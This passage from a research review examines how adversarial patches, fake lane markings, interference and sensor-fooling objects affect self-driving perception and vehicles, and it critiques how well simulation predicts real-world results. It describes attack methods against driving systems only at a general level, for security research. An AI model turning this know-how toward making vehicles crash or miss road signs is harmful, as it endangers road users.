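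They tested three versions of the driving software. One takes the distance to the junction from a map, another estimates it from the sign's apparent size, and the third also combines the camera's detections with signs stored on the map. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter defeated two of the three. The car stopped every time with the other version, presumably the one that uses stored signs, since the map still contains the sign when the camera misses it.

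The detailed results cover only nine of the 45 combinations. They include all five speeds in noon sunshine, but other light and weather conditions only at 25 mph. No attack caused a violation at that speed even in sunshine, so these results cannot show whether rain or low light weakens an attack that works. ShapeShifter at 10 mph in the rain would have been a better test. The results also include no ordinary stop sign as a control.

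### End-to-end models in a closed loop

The preceding tests used modular software. Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed loop in version 0.9.10.1 of the CARLA simulator. The simulator advanced to the next time step only after the model responded. The researchers applied each disturbance to every camera frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

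Each violation multiplied the driving score by a fixed penalty:

- 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian
- 0.6 for hitting another vehicle
- 0.65 for hitting a fixed object
- 0.7 for running a red light
- 0.8 for running a stop sign

A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and two vehicles scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18. The table shows the scores for two of the three disturbances: the simulated acoustic blur and the coloured stripes of strong electromagnetic interference.

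| Disturbance | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Stripes, every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Stripes, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Stripes, every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Both models did worse the more often the blur appeared, and both failed almost completely when it was constant. The frequency of the stripes had no consistent effect. Transfuser drove perfectly with stripes in every fourth frame but badly with stripes in every eleventh, while Interfuser did the reverse.

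Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes cover something important in the image. That may be true, but the scores also seem to come from single runs. Nearly all of them are exact products of the penalties, as in the example of 18, and the paper lists a whole number of collisions for each setting. Averages over several runs would rarely come out that way. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation is partly random and that one slightly different command can change how the surrounding traffic behaves. If each setting was run only once, nobody can separate the effect of the stripes from this variation.

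Interfuser's results show how large the variation may be. Its undisturbed score was 74.2 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. With interference, it finished the route without a violation in three of the nine settings and scored 100. Interference is unlikely to improve driving, so 74.2 is probably not a reliable baseline. The fall from 74.2 to 70 with occasional blur is therefore very weak evidence that the blur did harm, though the fall to 1.5 is too large to dismiss.

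A single score can also hide differences in how a vehicle fails. Transfuser scored close to zero with both constant blur and constant stripes, but the failure with blur was much more dangerous. The car had 11 collisions and ran three red lights with blur, while with stripes it moved about 3 metres, got stuck and committed no violation.

The same paper tests a defence open-loop, without connecting it to the car. The researchers trained a small network to recognise the three disturbances, and it correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which they made by adding disturbances to images from drives. This shows that the network can recognise the kinds of disturbance it was trained on. Whether a warning would prevent a crash depends on how the car responds, and the researchers leave this to future work.

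### Effects on connected vehicles

Some cars can send each other warnings by radio, so an error in one car might affect others. Shuvo and Hossain (2025) studied this in *PHANTOM*, using a picture on the road that looks like a real car from the height and distance of an approaching camera but distorted from most other positions. They designed it using the old detector YOLOv2 and tested it on four other detectors in CARLA, at 20 to 50 mph in different weather and light.

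They took 25 measurements for each metre of the approach and counted the frames in which the detector reported the false object with more than 80% confidence. Against Faster R-CNN, the picture worked in every frame from about 8 metres away. On a scale where 1 means the attack works throughout the stretch from 3 to 9 metres, it scored 0.71 against Faster R-CNN and 0.27 against RetinaNet. Rain lowered the Faster R-CNN score to 0.56.

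These tests took place in a driving simulator but measured only the detector's output, so they are component-level evaluations. There is nothing on the road to hit, so the danger comes from the car's reaction, although Shuvo and Hossain argue that 8 metres leaves too little time for a safe manoeuvre. A car that braked at 6 m/s² from 30 mph as soon as the picture appeared would still be travelling at about 20 mph when it reached the picture. The picture would then drop out of view, and how much longer the car kept braking would depend on the tracker. Suddenly losing 10 mph could cause a rear-end collision in dense traffic, but Shuvo and Hossain did not test this.

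The researchers separately simulated the effect on other vehicles by combining SUMO, which models traffic, with OMNeT++, which models radio networks. They assumed that a deceived car brakes hard and sends emergency messages, which go out ten times a second instead of once. The extra messages overloaded the network. The peak age of information, which is how old the latest data from another vehicle gets before an update replaces it, rose from 170 milliseconds to 287 with 60 vehicles and 321 with 120.

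At 30 mph, a car travels about 2 metres in the additional 151 milliseconds. That could matter to a system that relies on these messages for emergency braking, but the delay is small compared with a driver's reaction time. The delay also results largely from the assumed message rate, and a real breakdown that triggered the same messages would presumably load the network just as heavily. Comparing the false emergency with a real one would have shown whether the attack poses any special problem. The two simulations were also not connected, so detector errors in CARLA never caused a car in SUMO to brake.

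### Platforms that add hardware and people

*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform meant to connect these separate kinds of test. The platform is built on CARLA 0.9.15 and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. The models it can test include ten perception models, four end-to-end models and three based on large language models. It also supports Apollo and OpenPilot.

To simulate physical attacks, MetAdv draws the adversarial surface with a differentiable renderer and the rest of the scene with CARLA's own graphics. The differentiable renderer calculates how each pixel would change if the paint changed, which an optimiser can use to adjust the attack. An ordinary simulator can show what a camouflaged car looks like, but it cannot provide this information.

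The platform can also make the traffic more dangerous. A language model chooses a road user whose behaviour threatens the tested car, and the software then adds other vehicles on risky paths. This may expose failures that would not appear on a quiet road, but it makes the benign control even more important. If the tested car crashes when an adversarial object is present and another vehicle cuts in, researchers need to repeat the run with the same traffic and an ordinary object to find out which caused the crash.

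MetAdv supports hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests as well as software-in-the-loop tests. In the hardware tests, a person sits in a simulator cockpit and can interrupt the driving system. The vehicle tests use a physical car, and Liu and colleagues list two small laboratory vehicles and five commercial cars, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPENG. The platform can also record drivers' brain activity, eye movements and decisions to take over. A single experiment could therefore measure both whether an object deceives the car and whether the driver intervenes. The studies of the road patch and the cone had to test these separately. The three-page paper describes the system but reports no attack results, so it is unclear how well any of the attacks work on the listed cars.

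## How well simulation predicts real vehicles

In simulation, the adversarial cone and the road patch caused a crash in every run. These results matter for traffic only if a real car would have done the same. The argument for trusting them can be set out in steps:

1. Testing attacks on real roads is expensive and dangerous.
2. A simulator can repeat the same situation exactly, so researchers know what caused a difference between two runs.
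3. Carmakers use simulation to test their own software.
4. Where researchers have compared simulated and real driving, the results agree.
5. A crash in simulation is therefore good evidence that the attack would cause a crash on the road.

People use simulation because road testing is expensive and dangerous. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. These advantages don't show that a simulator predicts how real vehicles behave, since an inaccurate simulator would be just as cheap and safe.

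Industry use of simulators is also weak evidence that they predict real vehicles' behavior, because companies may have no better option. According to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, practitioners repeatedly raised the unresolved gap between simulation and reality. A simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. One participant said that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to fit a car's computer. An attack that works on the full model might therefore fail on the compressed one, or the reverse.

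The argument therefore depends on repeatability and on agreement with real driving. A simulator can produce a false alarm by showing a failure that would not happen in reality, or false confidence by missing one that would.

### The same scenario in two simulators

If two simulators are accurate, they should give the same result for the same scenario. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The software under test detects pedestrians and warns the driver, but does not brake. The scene had only one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

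A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous combinations. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all ending in a collision or near miss. The researchers called a scenario unsafe if the software also failed to detect the pedestrian, and safe otherwise. They then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

| Scenarios from | Unsafe at first | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Safe at first | Still safe in the other simulator |
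|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 133 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 164 (100%) |

The two simulators agreed on 94% of the scenarios from Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those from PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan scenarios that became safe in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, so the simulators must have moved them differently. In the other 45, there was still a collision or near miss, but the software detected the pedestrian. The software failed in both simulators when the car drove faster than about 72 km/h, which was the only failure pattern that appeared consistently in both.

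Some of the disagreement may come from the search for failures. A program that searches in one simulator will tend to find scenarios that depend on that simulator's peculiarities. An adversarial object optimised in a simulator could also depend on them, which is a good reason to test it in a different one. The simulators also date from 2018 and 2019, and newer versions may agree better.

Even in one simulator, repeated runs of the same scenario can give different results. In the Pro-SiVIC setup, about a fifth of the messages sent to the detection software never arrived, so Borg and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

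Repeating an old test is harder still if its simulator is no longer maintained. The cone and patch crashes both took place in LGSVL, which its developer, LG, stopped working on in 2022. Anyone repeating them has to get the old software running or rebuild the scenes in another simulator. Moving the much simpler pedestrian test took considerable engineering and a two-month research visit. If the patch failed in the new simulator, it would be unclear which simulator was wrong.

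*Two is Better Than One* (2023) proposes running tests in two simulators and prioritizing the failures that occur in both. For a lane-keeping model, this predicted failures on a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy of a physical system) better than either simulator alone. But a digital twin is also a simulation, so the result does not show how well the method predicts failures of a real car.

### One small car in simulation and in reality

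Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulation with a real vehicle, a small car on indoor tracks. They ran the same obstacle courses in four ways:

- Simulation: both the car and its sensor data were virtual.
- Simulated images: the real car drove, but its software received only simulated sensor data.
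- Mixed reality: the real car drove with its own sensors, and the researchers blended virtual objects into the sensor data.
- Reality: the real car drove round real obstacles.

The tests covered an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. Both completed the easiest course every time under all four ways of testing. The table shows how often the two systems hit an obstacle or left the road in three harder tests.

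| Driving system and test | Reality | Mixed reality | Simulated images | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Simulation produced a false alarm in the first test and false confidence in the other two. The false alarm is very unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008). The evidence for false confidence is weaker (p = 0.10 and 0.08).

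The main problem was perception. When the modular system received the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far at the same throttle setting, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Using the real car nearly eliminated these two errors, but the end-to-end network still failed near the bend in every run with simulated images. This is a problem for simulated tests of adversarial objects, because these objects attack perception.

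The researchers had trained the end-to-end network on real camera images, so simulated images were unfamiliar to it. A benign control can reveal this kind of false alarm, since a network that fails because of the graphics will also fail without an attack. OpenPilot kept its lane in simulation when there was no patch, so poor graphics alone did not cause the crashes, though they could still have made the software easier to fool. No control in the simulator can reveal false confidence, which shows up only when a real vehicle fails.

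Mixed reality reproduced the real results best. A similar method could insert a virtual adversarial object into a real car's camera images on a closed track, so the car would have nothing solid to hit. But the object would be added after the camera captured each image, so the test would leave out the effects of printing, the lens and lighting on the pattern. It is also unclear how far results from a small indoor car apply to a full-size one. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 survey, only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

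### Simulators built from real recordings

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly replaced hand-built graphics with images derived from real recordings. One approach is to reconstruct a real street in three dimensions and render it from wherever the simulated car goes. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system completed none of its three runs of a test scenario in an ordinary simulator, but all three when the simulator used Gaussian splatting, the reconstruction method behind AdvScene. With splatting, its path was also closer to the one it had taken in reality. The result is preliminary because there were so few runs, but it fits the false alarm in the small-car experiment.

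OpenPilot can now drive in such reconstructions too. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes tests of OpenPilot's standard model, with its weights unchanged, in three closed-loop simulators that render reconstructed real scenes. Researchers could therefore repeat the road-patch test with much newer software on a copy of a real street. In one of these simulators, however, the other vehicles only replay their recorded movements, so an oncoming truck would not brake or swerve. This could make a collision more likely than on the road.

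The other approach is a world model, a neural network that generates the camera images that would follow from the car's actions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested how much such images change a planner's decisions by passing real frames through the simulation and comparing the planner's output before and after. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames.

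This is good agreement, but the frames show ordinary driving, so it may not hold for attacks. An adversarial pattern may depend on details that make no difference to ordinary driving, and a network that generates plausible streets might smooth them out. Yuan and Zhang provide the closest direct evidence, comparing patches in reconstructed scenes with photographs of printed ones. The overall success rates differed by less than one percentage point, but the errors were larger at some distances and angles, as the earlier breakdown shows.

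### Reported agreement with road tests

Carmakers have better data for comparing simulation with real driving because they test the same software in both. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, compares the two for six versions of the company's driving model. The simulator ranked the versions in the same order as tests with real vehicles did. The correlation was −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because one measure counts successes and the other counts errors.

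Six versions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the strength of the first runs from about 0.24 to 0.99, and for the second from 0.09 to 0.98. The simulator may also predict other errors less well than it predicts lane changes and late braking.

Simulated results can also correlate with real ones without being accurate. If a simulator doubled the true collision rate of every version, its rates would correlate perfectly with the real ones. The error would not matter to a company choosing between versions, but someone judging whether an attack is practical needs to know the rate itself.

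Researchers can use a simulator that correlates with reality without trusting its absolute numbers. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes a way to do this with a statistical tool called a control variate. The researchers took events from road tests, such as junctions and bends, replayed two seconds of each recording and let the simulator continue for eight. Each real result then had a simulated partner. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

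real average + *β* × (average of all simulated runs − average of the paired simulated runs)

where *β* reflects how strongly the two kinds of result move together. If the paired runs happened to be unusually easy, their simulated average shows this, and the formula corrects the real average accordingly. With a correlation of *ρ* and a very large number of extra simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *ρ*² of its original value. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36%, so about a third as many real runs would give the same precision. For an attack, researchers would first have to measure this correlation with the adversarial object present, since the value for ordinary driving may not apply.

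Only 34 of the studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey measured safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compared sensor data or perception results and 96 compared driving behaviour such as speeds and paths. Two cars can follow nearly the same path even if only one clips a barrier, so similar paths are weak evidence of similar crash outcomes.

### An injected attack in a Toyota Camry

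Sato and colleagues tested part of what their simulation predicted in a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot installed. They first recorded the lane lines that OpenPilot's network detected during a simulated attack at 45 km/h. They then modified the Camry's software to replace the live lane detections with this recording, a method called trace injection. OpenPilot calculated the steering from the false lines and turned the car's wheels.

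The tests took place in daylight on a rarely used dead-end road. Cardboard boxes just outside the lane represented barriers and oncoming vehicles. The Camry hit them in all ten runs with the attack, five times with its front and five times with its side. In ten runs without the attack, it never touched them.

The car's safety features were on, but none of them prevented a collision:

- Lane departure warning stayed silent because it uses the same lane detections that the attack had replaced.
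- Adaptive cruise control did nothing because there was no vehicle ahead to follow.
- Forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before the impact.
- Automatic emergency braking never acted.

At 45 km/h, a car covers less than 6 metres in 0.46 seconds. Even if the car had braked at 6 m/s² from the moment of the warning, it would have slowed only to about 35 km/h before the impact. The warning was clearly too late for a driver who had not already noticed the swerve.

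The result for emergency braking is harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues suggest that the system did not act because, according to the car's manual, it brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. The boxes were also outside the car's path until it swerved, and cardboard reflects radar much more weakly than a truck. Driving straight at the boxes without an attack would have shown whether the system brakes for cardboard. The five warnings suggest that the car detected the boxes at least some of the time.

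In the trials, a real car's steering responded to these false lane lines strongly enough to take the car out of its lane. This supports the simulator's model of the car's movement, which could easily have been wrong. But trace injection skips every earlier step, including the printed patch, the light, the camera and the lane-detection network. The researchers relied on their miniature tests for those steps, and the camera was stationary in those tests.

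The test also leaves out feedback from the Camry's movement to its perception. The recorded lane lines come from the simulated car's path and stay the same whatever the Camry does. If the Camry drifts only 20 centimetres in a second when the simulated car drifted 40, a real patch would look different to its camera and the network might output different lines, but the recording continues as if the car had drifted 40. The test is closed-loop for steering but open-loop for perception, so it could exaggerate or understate the effect of a real patch.

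All ten runs also used the same kind of trace on the same road, so they support a collision rate above about 74% for the road patch only under those conditions.

### Small platforms and a sensor-fusion testbed

Small vehicles let researchers run closed-loop tests without risk to people. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026) tested attacks on two low-cost platforms, JetRacer and Yahboom. On both, a small network, ResNet-18, predicted the point to steer towards from a single camera's image. Each 13-second run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. Steering deviation, processing time per frame and frames per second were measured.

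Most of the attacks were digital and assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. Tampering with the steering commands produced large deviations and required hardly any extra computing. Flooding or delaying the system slowed it down but had little effect on the steering. Altering the pixels of each frame in many small steps affected the steering and also slowed the system, because the vehicle's own processor had to calculate the changes during the drive. A printed object would not cause this slowdown.

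One attack passed through the camera. A projector cast false lane lines onto the track, and the vehicle's steering deviated strongly. This is evidence that a false marking can steer a moving vehicle, but the vehicles travelled at only 1 to 2 metres a second. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, they moved at most 7 centimetres between frames, whereas a car at 50 km/h would move 46 centimetres. The network therefore had many more frames to react to each metre of false line than it would in a car at that speed. The platforms also had no second sensor to check the camera against.

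Zhu, Miao and colleagues addressed that limitation in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They tried to hide a vehicle from a system that combines camera, LiDAR and radar, and they used objects that affect all three sensors at once. Each object is a piece of cardboard with a coloured pattern and a metal surface. The pattern acts on the camera, the object's shape and position alter the LiDAR point cloud, and the metal deflects radar waves so less of the vehicle's echo returns. Radar software ignores echoes below a threshold to avoid false alarms, so the object does not have to cover the whole vehicle.

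On a real vehicle testbed, two small objects continuously hid the target vehicle from the fused perception system. This weakens the assumption that an attacker can't deceive three kinds of sensor at once. It also shows why hardware tests are useful, because a simulator with a crude model of radar reflections could miss the effect.

The attack would still be hard to use on a road. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole fusion system and can choose the road, the weather and the target vehicle. In their main example, drones hold the objects at precise positions and angles in front of the victim, which would be very noticeable while it lasted. The evidence that the attack could lead to a collision comes from a separate evaluation with Baidu Apollo, so the testbed result mainly concerns perception.

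### Attacks on commercial cars

None of these tests used the complete system of a car on sale. An early study that did, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported in 2019 that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. The result showed that such attacks were possible, but it could not show how many other cars were vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test, trying their three rebuilt attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They designed each attack on two research models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. Not every car recognised both stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, so there were five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of pair and altered version.

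| Car and sign | Ordinary sign recognised | Altered versions that hid the sign | Car remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful versions were RP₂ designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, and each worked in all three runs. Published success rates on other models predicted these results poorly. FTE had the highest published rate, at 89.8%, and had also fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP₂ had the lowest rate, at 18.9%, but worked in one of its ten combinations.

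The measure of success was whether the dashboard showed the sign when the driver needed it. The test covered a real camera and a complete commercial recognition system but no driving decisions, since no car braked for a sign or drove through a junction by itself.

The conditions were also narrow. The researchers tested on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, and the cars approached from about 50 metres away at 8 km/h, the speed limit of the car park. A full set of signs took more than two hours per car, so adding many more runs would have meant testing in different light. Simulation is attractive because it avoids this problem.

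Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it includes all the sales of five brands. The researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

### Sign memory

To find out why most of the attacks failed, the researchers tested how long each car keeps a detected sign in memory. They held an ordinary sign in front of the stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, and drove past the spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded as if the sign were still there in every run, while Car 1 never did.

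Against such a memory, a hiding attack works with probability *pⁿ*, where *n* is the number of chances the car has to store the sign and *p* is the attack's success rate at each. If the car recognises an ordinary sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a detection, then

*n* ≈ *d* / (*vt*)

Wang, Xie and colleagues use a version of this calculation in which *p* can vary with distance. They applied it to measurements of the printed signs, tested on six research models that the attacks were not designed for. The average success rate was 39.1% per frame but 12.6% for the whole approach to the sign, which is much closer to the 6.7% they had observed on the cars.

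They conclude that memory may be a major reason for the failures. The formula makes this plausible, but the test results offer little support. Car 1 had no such memory, yet it resisted all six versions of the stop sign. Car 2 had one and was the only car that any attack fooled. Four cars are too few to rule out an effect of memory, but the failures on Car 1 must have another cause. The simplest explanation is that the attacks did not transfer to its detector.

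If memory matters, the low test speed made the attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose *d* is 30 metres, *t* is one second and *p* is 0.9. At the test speed of 8 km/h, the car has about 13 chances to store the sign, and the attack succeeds about 24% of the time. At 48 km/h, a more typical speed for a road with stop signs, the car has about two chances, and the attack succeeds about 79% of the time. The success rate at driving speed could therefore be higher than in the car park, although chances so close together are unlikely to be independent.

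Memory makes faking a sign easier. For the SIB attack, the same kind of calculation on research models gives success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one. The tests on the four cars covered only hiding signs, not faking them or changing one into another, so their low success rate is no reason to think the cars would also ignore a fake sign.

Wang, Xie and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars and agreed not to identify the models. They name only five candidates and tested four of them: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They do not report whether any manufacturer replied or changed its software. The agreement protects owners of the vulnerable car but makes it hard for other researchers to repeat the test on the same model or check whether an update has fixed the problem.
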